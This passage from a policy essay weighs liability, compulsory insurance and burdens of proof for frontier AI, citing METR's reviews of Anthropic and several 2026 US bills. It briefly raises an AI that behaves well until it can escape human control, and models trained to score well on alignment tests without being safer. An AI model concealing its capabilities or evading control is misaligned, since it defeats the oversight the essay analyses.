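Now suppose the insurer covers 10,000 businesses that all use the same AI model. Each year, the model has a 1% chance of failing everywhere at once, which would cost each business $300,000. The average claim is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $3 billion in a bad one. If it charges $300 and the model fails in the first year, the insurer goes bankrupt. It could hold $3 billion in reserve, but that is expensive, so it would have to charge much more.

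Insurers also need a way to estimate the 1%, usually from past claims, and a limit on how much they could lose. An AI catastrophe is about as bad a risk as possible for an insurer because it would hit everyone at once, there are no past cases, and the losses could exceed the capital of the whole insurance industry.

Some insurers are already trying to avoid covering AI risks, though much smaller ones than these. In 2025 AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from corporate policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, which draws on Financial Times reporting. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to claims from any use of AI, and AIG told Illinois regulators that it expected claims related to generative AI to increase. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to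 avoid liability for AI lawsuits* links the requests to insurers' fear of "systemic, correlated losses", the problem in the second example.

In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy language for the industry, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. The definition quoted in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* includes any trained model that can create text, images, audio, video or code, so it would apply to every leading chatbot. By July, more and more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the three exclusions, according to a lawyer interviewed for Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

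The exclusions are only weak evidence that nobody will insure frontier developers. They mostly concern ordinary businesses that use AI, and insurers often exclude a new risk from general policies so that they can sell separate cover for it. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* describes new AI policies from Munich Re and from the start-up Armilla with Lloyd's of London, which suggest that insurers can price some AI risks. But the existence of insurance for businesses against chatbot errors doesn't mean that anyone would sell a developer $9 trillion of cover against a catastrophe.

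### Charging for the near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a way to deter harms that nobody could pay for or insure. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that its developer can pay for, but the accident could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the developer took. US courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless behavior, a requirement Weil would drop in these cases.

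In the example above, the developer ignores $9 billion of society's $10 billion expected loss. Suppose the system also has a 5% chance of causing a minor accident instead of the catastrophe, and the $3 billion safeguard would prevent both. Punitive damages of $180 billion for the minor accident would add 5% of $180 billion, or $9 billion, to the developer's expected costs. The developer would then face the full $10 billion expected loss, so it would buy the safeguard.

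This works only if minor accidents are common enough. If the chance of one is below 0.2%, which is twice the chance of the catastrophe, the developer won't buy the safeguard even if the court would take everything it owns. Weil's proposal is therefore best suited to dangers that tend to cause minor accidents before a catastrophe. It would do little about an AI system that behaves well until it is capable enough to escape human control, because there might be no minor accident to punish.

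The court would also have to estimate how likely the catastrophe was. A regulator deciding whether to allow the release would have to make the same estimate, but the court would know more because it could study an actual accident. A company could also respond by preventing minor accidents without making the catastrophe less likely, unless the court noticed and adjusted the damages.

Punitive damages also face a legal obstacle, because the US Supreme Court has said that few awards much above nine times the victim's compensation will be constitutional. If the minor accident did $100 million in harm, an award of $180 billion would be 1,800 times as large. Developers might also be unable to insure against such awards. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) describes a new standard exclusion for punitive damages, proposed to take effect in January 2026. Without insurance, a developer would have to pay the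 award itself, which isn't necessarily bad for deterrence, but its assets would still limit what the court can collect.

### Compulsory insurance and shared pools

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, and more of it for more dangerous systems. In the example, the developer and its insurer would need at least $3 trillion at stake between them to make the $3 billion safeguard worth buying. The developer has $1 trillion, so the policy would have to cover another $2 trillion. A $100 billion policy would still give an insurer a reason to look for problems. But insurers can be judgment-proof too, and this one would treat a $10 trillion catastrophe as a $100 billion one.

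Compulsory insurance could work much like a requirement to prove safety. An insurer can refuse to cover a system because the developer's evidence is too weak, without showing that the system is dangerous. A developer that can't legally operate without cover would then have to wait. The law would therefore put the burden of persuasion on the developer and let insurers decide how much evidence is enough. This should trouble people who favor liability because it doesn't require developers to get permission. Others may prefer insurers to a government regulator, because insurers have to cover some developers to make money.

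Nuclear power has handled a similar problem with private insurance, a shared fund and help from the state. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability for an accident. Each US reactor operator buys private insurance, and after a serious accident all operators must contribute to the shared fund. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide what to do about losses above that. Kierans and colleagues note that the cap helps victims get paid quickly but does nothing to reduce the harm itself.

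A pool could improve developers' incentives if its members can monitor one another. Suppose five developers, each with $1 trillion, agree to pay for one another's catastrophes. If one runs the 0.1% risk described above, the other four together expect to lose $4 billion, so they would be better off paying for the $3 billion safeguard themselves. US reactor operators do inspect one another, through an institute they founded after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. But those operators mostly don't compete for the same customers, while AI developers would have to show their closest rivals how their models work.

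State backing beyond the pool would help victims but wouldn't make developers more careful, since taxpayers would bear the extra losses. The government could also reasonably ask for something in return. Kierans and colleagues suggest using a limit on liability to persuade AI developers to accept certification by a federal body.

US nuclear reactors have insurance and a shared pool, but they still need a license before they can operate, so their example doesn't show that liability can replace proof of safety in advance.

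### Limiting liability, or adding to it

In 2026, Illinois legislators considered a bill, SB 3444, that offered the public a much worse bargain. It would protect frontier developers from liability for critical harms, such as the deaths of 100 people, if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Unlike the nuclear scheme, it would not require a license or a fund for victims. In the running example, a developer that was careless but not reckless would expect to lose nothing instead of $1 billion, so it would have even less reason to buy the safeguard.

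Supporters of limits on liability can argue that unlimited liability would scare companies away from useful work. This argument is least persuasive for catastrophes, because a developer's liability for those is already limited to what it owns.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, took the opposite view in November 2026 while setting out principles for federal legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as calling for regulation "*in addition to* existing product liability rules, not either alone". Amodei also thinks that complying with the regulations should not protect a company from lawsuits. His position is significant because his own company would face both regulation and liability. However, he wants companies to be liable only when they fail to take reasonable care, which is less than Weil asks for.

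Economic theory supports using both liability and regulation. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) assumes that regulators make mistakes because they lack information, and that liability deters too little because some parties escape lawsuits or can't pay. In this model, neither is always better, and using both generally helps. For AI, a regulator could require the precautions it knows about, while the threat of lawsuits would give developers a reason to address dangers that only they can see. If official approval protected developers from lawsuits, they would have less reason to look for dangers the regulator had missed.

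### Is regulation enough, or must the burden move?

The judgment-proof problem is a good reason for compulsory rules that apply before harm occurs, but it doesn't follow that developers should have to prove safety. If the regulator knows that a $3 billion safeguard would remove the danger, it can order every developer to install it. California and New York could add such an order to their laws without shifting the burden of persuasion.

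Moving the burden of proof to the developer becomes more attractive when the regulator doesn't know which safeguard is needed or how large the risk is. The developer shouldn't decide alone what happens in the meantime, because it will accept risks of up to 9% when society's limit is 1%. But a regulator could make that decision and still allow release unless there is good evidence of danger.

Another argument for making the developer wait is that the mistake of blocking a safe system is more likely to be corrected than the mistake of approving a dangerous one. A regulator can end a delay, even if it can't undo all the harm the delay did, and a developer that loses money every day has a strong incentive to produce the evidence that would end it. The victims of a wrongly approved system may not know that they are at risk until it is too late.

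The argument also implies that small developers should be covered. Companies are judgment-proof when the harm they might do is large compared with what they own, so a start-up with $50 million and a dangerous model has even less to lose than a giant with the same model. Yet California's revenue threshold spares the start-up. That may be sensible if only rich companies can afford to train dangerous models, but under a law based on the judgment-proof problem, coverage would depend first on what the model can do, and the rules would be stricter for a developer that couldn't pay for the harm.

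## Who can produce the safety evidence most cheaply?

A regulator that wants to know how dangerous a new model is can run its own investigation or make the developer hand over evidence. The developer starts with much more information. It knows what data it trained the model on, so it can check whether a good score on a safety test just means that the model was trained on similar questions. It has the results of tests the model failed, including unpublished failures it has since fixed. It knows what went wrong when its own staff used the model. It often also has newer models that nobody outside the company has seen.

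Those unreleased models can change what the public evidence seems to show. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tried to work out whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic had made one unusual jump and otherwise kept to its old pace. That is very hard to believe given the scores of the unreleased models, which METR could get only from Anthropic.

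In the blog post *Shifting the burden of proof*, Akash Wasil, lead author of *Affirmative safety*, treats developers' advantage in producing safety evidence as a reason to give them the burden of proof. Wasil expects independent auditors to have less money, less expertise and less access to the newest models than developers, and expects many of the best tests to come from inside the companies. But the same advantage can support a much weaker law. Singer and colleagues explain that California lets companies design their own precautions because they hold much of the expertise.

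### The least-cost principle

Economists who study courts have a general principle that whoever can produce the evidence at the least cost should have to produce it. In *Commons Ignorance*, the law professor Wendy Wagner (2004) applied similar reasoning to pollution and toxic products. A company that makes a chemical can usually study its effects more cheaply than anyone else, but if a victim or regulator has to prove harm, the company has good reason not to look, because a study that finds harm will hurt it. An AI developer that is allowed to release a model after an inconclusive test is in much the same position, since a more thorough test can only delay or prevent the release.

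The model in Hay and Spier's *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (1997) is less favorable to moving the burden than one might expect. In it, both sides know the truth and the evidence is conclusive, so a party with the burden presents evidence only when it will win. A regulator with the burden would therefore spend money proving its case only against dangerous models, while a developer with the burden would do so only for safe ones.

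Suppose a share x of models is dangerous. The average cost per model is then x times the cost of proving one dangerous if the regulator bears the burden of proof, and (1 − x) times the cost of proving one safe if the developer does. Say the regulator needs $20 million to prove that a model is dangerous, and a developer needs $1 million to prove that one is safe. If 10% of models are dangerous, the average is $2 million with the burden on the regulator and $0.9 million with it on the developer, so the developer should bear it. If only 1% are dangerous, the averages are $0.2 million and $0.99 million, so the regulator should bear it even though each case costs it 20 times as much. The two averages are equal when x is 1/21, or about 5%.

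Developers' easy access to the evidence isn't enough to justify making all of them prove their models are safe, because that can be wasteful when nearly all models are safe.

However, the result at 1% depends on the regulator knowing which models to investigate. If it has to investigate all of them, it spends $20 million on each, and the developer can produce the evidence for less, however few models are dangerous. To match the developer's cost, the regulator would have to investigate only about 1 model in 20 without missing a dangerous one. For most products, regulators can use complaints and injuries to choose what to investigate, but these help less with a model whose first serious accident could be a catastrophe.

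Developers don't always know whether their models are safe either. Those that don't will have to test the dangerous models too, but this only raises the average cost from $0.99 million to $1 million.

Hay and Spier's comparison also leaves out the harm from mistakes, because it assumes that the evidence is conclusive. If wrongly releasing a dangerous model would cause $10 billion in harm, an extra 1 in 12,500 chance of that mistake would cancel the $0.8 million saved by giving the regulator the burden at x = 1%. With stakes this high, it matters much more who can produce good evidence than who can produce it cheaply. Often the same party can do both, for the same reasons, but a developer also has a motive to produce evidence that makes its model look safer than it is.

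### When silence is bad news

A law might be unnecessary if developers with good evidence would publish it anyway. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981 that, under certain conditions, almost all of them will. Suppose five developers have models with risks of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, and each can prove its figure. If they all stay silent, customers will assume the average, 3%. The developers at 1% and 2% therefore gain by revealing their figures. Customers then assume that the other three average 4%, so the developer at 3% reveals its figure, and then the one at 4% does too. Only the developer at 5% stays silent, and customers can infer its figure.

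This works only if customers know that each developer has a figure, can check it, and draw the right conclusion when they don't get it. Revealing it must also cost the developer nothing. In AI, each of these can fail:

- A developer may have no figure because it never ran the test.
- Outsiders may be unable to check a figure without access to the model.
- Customers may not think about what is missing. In a laboratory experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, people were too trusting of players who stayed silent, and players with bad news took advantage of this.
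- Publishing a result may give away trade secrets or teach criminals what the model can do, so a developer with good news may keep quiet as well.

A law can make missing results easier to interpret. If every developer has to run a certain test, a missing result can't mean that nobody looked. If results go to a regulator in confidence, secrecy is a weaker excuse for withholding them. But the regulator has to know which tests to order. Giving developers the burden of persuasion avoids that problem because they have to think of the tests themselves. The regulator also doesn't have to guess why a result is missing, since the release has to wait whatever the reason.

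### Evidence in the other side's hands

Christopher Weeramantry, a judge on the International Court of Justice, gave a reason for shifting the burden of proof that doesn't depend on how common danger is. In 1995, after France announced underground nuclear tests in the South Pacific, New Zealand asked the court to reopen a 1974 case against French testing. The court refused by 12 votes to 3 because the older case concerned atmospheric tests. In dissent, Weeramantry wrote that a country complaining of irreversible environmental damage may struggle to prove it, because the country causing the damage may hold most of the information. He saw the precautionary principle as environmental law's answer to this problem, since it would require the country with the information to show that its activity is safe.

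In Hay and Spier's terms, this is the case where the complaining side can't get the evidence at all. Its cost of producing evidence is effectively infinite, so the other side should bear the burden of proof however rare the danger is.

Druzin and colleagues, who apply the precautionary principle to AI, note that most experts who warn of extinction say the risk is too unclear to dismiss, not that it is likely. Weeramantry's point strengthens this argument for regulation, because the risk is unclear to outsiders partly because companies keep the relevant evidence to themselves. It would be unfair for a company to win by default because it hadn't provided evidence that it could have.

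The comparison has limits. A dissent isn't binding, and the argument justifies moving the burden only for evidence that the developer has or could get. The developer may not know some of what a regulator wants to know about a model, such as why it behaves as it does. The argument is also much weaker if outsiders can get the evidence another way, for example by inspecting the company.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

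From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff. Anthropic let METR see training metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

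METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

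Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still publish its main conclusions and point out where a redaction mattered.

Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers go faster. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The reason is respectable, since people who worry about a race between AI companies shouldn't want to speed up the slower ones. But a company protecting its lead would want to give the same reason, and an outsider can't tell how much of the missing material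 it covers.

Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. By Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning, people should assume that the split would have looked bad. But there could easily be an innocent explanation, and nobody outside the company can rule one out.

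METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97. The public statement matched the central estimate, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

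METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The disagreement is fairly reassuring because METR saw the private evidence and accepted Anthropic's main conclusion. It also shows why a regulator should see that evidence, since someone who read only the public version would have had little reason to ask whether the models had crossed the threshold.

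Evidence that a company can easily produce isn't always good. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report relied on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey. When METR (2026) reviewed the report in May, it found that this evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. Its criticisms included the survey's sample size and how the company had framed the questions. Only Anthropic could easily survey its own staff, but it wasn't necessarily the best judge of how to design the survey.

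### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outsiders also depend on what a company's employees feel free to tell them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

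The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak says that the company objected to the way Korbak had communicated with METR, and that communicating with METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

An outsider can't tell who is right, because OpenAI holds most of the evidence that would settle it. Companies do need rules about sensitive information, and an employee could break them while talking to an evaluator. But whatever happened, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell METR. California's law protects safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain people within the company, but it doesn't cover reports to a private evaluator.

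If the law specified what developers must hand over, employees wouldn't have to decide how much an evaluator may know. This supports legally requiring developers to bear the burden of production, but it has no bearing on who should lose when the evidence is inconclusive.

### Choosing which results to show

A developer that produces the evidence can also select it. This problem is familiar in medicine, where drug companies run trials of their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed studies of drugs and medical devices and found that those sponsored by the manufacturer were about 27% more likely than others to conclude that the product worked. The sponsored studies didn't look worse by the usual measures of quality, so checking their methods might not have revealed anything wrong. Some of the gap could be innocent, since companies may be good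 at picking products that work.

Turner and colleagues (2008) found clearer evidence of selection in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*. They compared the trial results drug companies had reported to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines, with those in medical journals. The FDA considered 38 of 74 trials positive, and journals published 37 of those 38. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared, 11 appeared in a form that made the result look positive, and only 3 appeared as negative. A doctor who read every published trial would have thought that 94% were positive, but the FDA considered only 51% of all the trials positive.

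Selective publication is a serious problem for laws that let developers decide what to publish. It is a much weaker objection to giving developers the burden of production. Drug companies ran all 74 trials themselves, and the FDA still knew about the ones with unfavorable results because companies had to register a trial with it in advance if they wanted to use that trial to get a drug approved. An AI law could likewise make developers register their safety tests with a regulator before running them and hand over every result.

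A rule that tests must be registered in advance would be harder to enforce for AI than for drugs. A drug trial takes months and involves hospitals and patients, so it is difficult to hide, but an AI developer can run a safety test in an afternoon and register it only if the model passes. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing a certain kind of test. If the developer tries ten independent versions and reports only the best result, the chance of reporting a pass rises to 89%.

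A developer can also influence the result through the software around the model, such as the tools that let it search the web or run code. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, has said better software of this kind can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A developer that wants to show its model can't do something dangerous could therefore test it with poor tools. It could also train the model to do well on the tests without making it any safer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says it is hard for outsiders to tell whether companies got their good scores on alignment tests this way.

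### Evaluators with a right of access

The usual reply to selective evidence is to have someone other than the developer choose the tests. This is promising, but so far evaluators have depended on the company for information and given it a say in what they publish. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, it relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. METR had ten business days to test the model itself, and Anthropic could edit the summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it didn't ask for any redactions.

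The terms have since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's, so that outsiders could understand the company's systems nearly as well as the company does. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic can no longer veto findings. Anthropic can require redactions only in categories set in advance, but it decides what falls into them.

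Even so, Anthropic can offer worse terms next year, and other developers can offer none. METR has acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team also received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. These disclosures are honest, but they also show how much a small evaluator depends on the companies it evaluates.

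Anthropic compares its arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. But bank examiners work for the government and have a legal right to see the bank's records, so the bank can't redact anything before they read it. They also keep most of what they learn confidential. A similar arrangement for AI would let a regulator see everything Anthropic removed from METR's assessment without revealing it to competitors.

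Cotra, who works at METR, gives a good reason not to keep everything confidential. If evaluators publish only their conclusions, nobody can tell whether they did a good job, and companies can pick the friendliest evaluators. Some federal bills would partly address this by licensing evaluators, but a license doesn't let other scientists check a particular judgment. Cotra also thinks the priority should be to produce much more evidence, because companies' current claims about loss of control are too vague to verify. So evaluators need to look for problems that developers haven't reported, as well as check what developers do report.

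A right of access would weaken the least-cost argument for putting the whole burden on developers. METR's assessment took about half a year of one person's work, which is very little by the standards of frontier AI, though it relied on records and interviews and didn't test the unreleased models. Suppose access cuts the regulator's cost from $20 million to $3 million a case. If 10% of models are dangerous and the regulator knows which ones to investigate, putting the burden on the regulator costs an average of $0.3 million per model, compared with $0.9 million for putting it on the developer. If the regulator has to investigate every model, its burden still costs about three times as much as the developer's.

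A sensible law would probably divide the work. Developers would hand over the records and test results they already have, and evaluators would choose and run some further tests on the actual model. The evaluators would need access by the time the developer's own staff start using the model widely. Even with very good access, both sides will sometimes be unsure whether a model is dangerous, so the law would also need a rule for whether the developer can go ahead in that case.

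## Can a regulator prove harm before it happens?

If the law lets a developer release a model unless a regulator can show that it is dangerous, the regulator has to show this before the model has hurt anybody, when most of the evidence about it is inside the company. The regulator can ask for that evidence, but the company may reply that the request is unjustified, and the regulator can't show otherwise without the evidence. The model then goes on sale, and if it is dangerous, the regulator gets proof only after people have been hurt.

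Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the US Environmental Protection Agency could usually order a company to test a chemical only after finding that it might pose an unreasonable risk or that large amounts of it reached people or the environment. But the agency often needed test results to show that a chemical might pose such a risk. In 2016, Congress let the agency order tests without first making either finding.

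The technology scholar David Collingridge described a more general dilemma in 1980. Society can easily change a new technology but doesn't know what effects it will have, and by the time the effects are clear, the technology is hard to change. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei cites this dilemma to explain why Anthropic had until then asked mainly for transparency laws. Earlier rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the most important risks. So not knowing a technology's effects can be a reason for legislators to wait, as well as a reason to make developers wait.

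A regulator is completely unable to act before harm occurs only if it bears the burden of proof, must prove actual harm, and can't get the evidence in advance. A legislature could change any of these conditions, so the problem doesn't by itself justify making developers prove safety.

### Ten years of ephedra

Ephedra is a plant that contains ephedrine, a stimulant that raises heart rate and blood pressure. Many Americans used to take ephedra to lose weight. Under the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994, companies could sell it without first showing that it was safe. To remove it from the market, the FDA had to show a "significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury". The Act required the government to prove every element of its case and courts to decide the issues without deferring to the agency.

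In principle, the FDA had to prove only a risk and could act before anyone died. But companies had no duty to test their products or pass on complaints, so most of the evidence came from people who had already fallen ill.

The FDA was receiving reports of harm by the time the Act passed. In March 1996 Peter Schlendorf, a 20-year-old student, died after taking an ephedra product on spring break in Florida. In June 1997, after receiving more than 800 reports of harm, the FDA proposed dose limits and warning labels. Congress's auditors criticized the evidence for the limits in 1999, and the agency withdrew most of the proposal in 2000. Later that year the doctors Christine Haller and Neal Benowitz published a review of 140 more recent reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They judged that ephedra had definitely, probably or possibly contributed to the harm in 62% of them, including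 ten deaths.

Metabolife, a leading seller, had told the FDA that it knew of no serious harm to its customers. In 2002, as prosecutors began to investigate, it handed over more than 13,000 complaints. Congress's auditors later found reports of 18 heart attacks, 26 strokes, 43 seizures and 5 deaths in the company's records.

In February 2003 Steve Bechler, a 23-year-old pitcher for the Baltimore Orioles, died of heatstroke, and the medical examiner named ephedra as a contributing factor. The FDA announced a ban that December, and it took effect on April 12, 2004, nine and a half years after the Act. By then the agency had linked about 155 deaths to ephedra through reports, though such reports can't show that it caused each one. A manufacturer challenged the ban on low doses, and the FDA didn't win that case on appeal until August 2006.

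The burden of proof doesn't explain all of the delay. The FDA eventually won without proving that ephedra had caused any particular death. It argued that the risks outweighed the benefit of modest weight loss, and it might have won with that argument sooner. The government could also have suspended ephedra immediately by declaring an imminent hazard, but it never did. Still, if ephedra had needed approval as a new drug, inconclusive evidence would have kept it off the market.

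A government inspector estimated in 2001 that the FDA heard about fewer than 1% of injuries from supplements. At a rate of 1%, an agency that wants 100 reports before it acts has to wait for 10,000 injuries. Waiting for injuries is bad when a product hurts people one at a time, and much worse when the first harm could be a catastrophe.

### An evaluator that cannot say no

In 2026 AI companies and members of Congress produced several plans for federal law, which differ a lot in who has to convince whom. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on June 2, is the least demanding for developers. It would require a federal evaluation of the most capable models before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, would run the evaluations once it had the staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend safeguards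 but couldn't approve or block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

The developer would therefore bear some of the burden of production, but nobody would bear the burden of persuasion, because CAISI would have no decision to make. Even if CAISI found clear evidence of danger, the developer could go ahead.

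In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique that borrows the blueprint's title, Khan (2026) argues that this "mandatory" evaluation is closer to advisory. Khan acknowledges good reasons not to give one government body a veto over releases and thinks disclosure and liability may be enough for most risks, but neither can undo a catastrophe. The deadline also makes the evaluation weakest when CAISI is busiest. Khan suggests that a missed deadline could lead to a limited extension instead of automatic permission.

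The 1976 chemicals law originally let a company start making a new chemical if the EPA hadn't acted within a review period, normally 90 days. In 2016 Congress changed the law so that the company has to wait for a decision even if the EPA is late. That protects the public when the agency is overworked, but companies suffer for its delays. A deadline like OpenAI's would instead put the public at risk when CAISI is late. It could even reward a developer for answering CAISI's questions slowly, unless the clock stopped while CAISI waited for the answers.

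### Anthropic's framework and the comparison with airplanes

Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* eight days after OpenAI's blueprint. It sets out several ways to block or deter unsafe models, without settling on one. Under the main option, a government agency could act in any of these situations:

- The developer hasn't completed and published the required risk reports or independent evaluation.
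- The evaluator wasn't qualified or independent enough.
- The evaluator didn't get enough time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could then fine the developer or stop it from deploying further models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict models already in use.

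This would spare the regulator much of the difficulty of proving harm in advance, because it's easy to prove that a test is missing, and nobody has to get hurt first. But if a competent evaluator does all the required work and still can't tell whether the model is dangerous, none of the four grounds applies and the release goes ahead. An optional safeguard would also forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of the risk. The developer would bear an enforceable burden of production, but not the burden of persuasion.

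Amodei's essay, published with the framework, makes the proposal sound stricter. It compares frontier models to airplanes and says the government should block or reverse their release if they "do not meet high standards of safety". The manufacturer of a new airliner has to show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the design meets the agency's rules. Under one rule, failures that would destroy the aircraft must be extremely improbable, which usually means less than about once in a billion flight hours. The FAA doesn't certify the airliner if the evidence is inconclusive.

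But Amodei's specific proposals would let the government block a model if someone determines, based on an outside assessment, that its risks are unacceptable. An inconclusive assessment wouldn't be enough to stop a release. If AI law followed the FAA's approach to new designs, it would put the burden of persuasion on developers. Amodei says, though, that stricter measures may become necessary if AI starts to look less like airplanes and more like nuclear material that could be made into weapons.

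Aviation also shows that the burden of proving harm can fall back on the regulator after approval. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017. One crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA warned pilots but let the planes keep flying, even though its own analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Another crashed in March 2019, killing 157, and the FAA grounded the planes three days later. Boeing had to prove its case before the planes entered service, but once they were flying, the FAA wanted a strong reason to ground them. An AI law would need a rule for models already in use as well as for new ones.

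### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use, but only if the Secretary finds an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of an incident big enough to count as catastrophic under California's law. Read literally, "present or impending" describes the risk, so the harm itself could be some way off, though a court might read "imminent" more strictly.

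The bill would let the Secretary issue a provisional order before any hearing, based on a preliminary determination. The order takes effect when the company receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The company can ask for a hearing, where the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office confirms that the Secretary bears the burden of justifying the order. But the Secretary also decides the outcome, so this burden isn't much of an obstacle. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making a fresh finding. A court can overturn a final order if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but generally can't suspend a provisional one.

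The bill also gives the Secretary a source of evidence. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside assessor with access to unredacted records, who would report at least every six months. The assessor would judge whether precautions are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks, which is much like asking whether p is below B/(B + L). An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but this duty wouldn't apply if the assessor couldn't tell whether there was such a risk.

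The bill has made little visible progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since the bill was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted the committee to take it up in September. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

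The Senate may have come closer to shifting the burden of proof to developers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), drawing on Reuters' reporting, describes a draft that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September. Developers would have a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophe, and the government could block certain models it judged unsafe. The company could then challenge the decision in federal court. The senators hadn't published any text.

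A later Reuters story, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarized in *美参议院酝酿AI监管立法* (2026), adds that the Commerce Secretary could require developers to prove that they took reasonable precautions and could send government reviewers to test their products. Developers would then bear a burden of persuasion about their conduct rather than their model's safety. A developer might take every reasonable precaution and still have a dangerous model, particularly if nobody knows which precautions work. Reuters couldn't establish what would count as reasonable.

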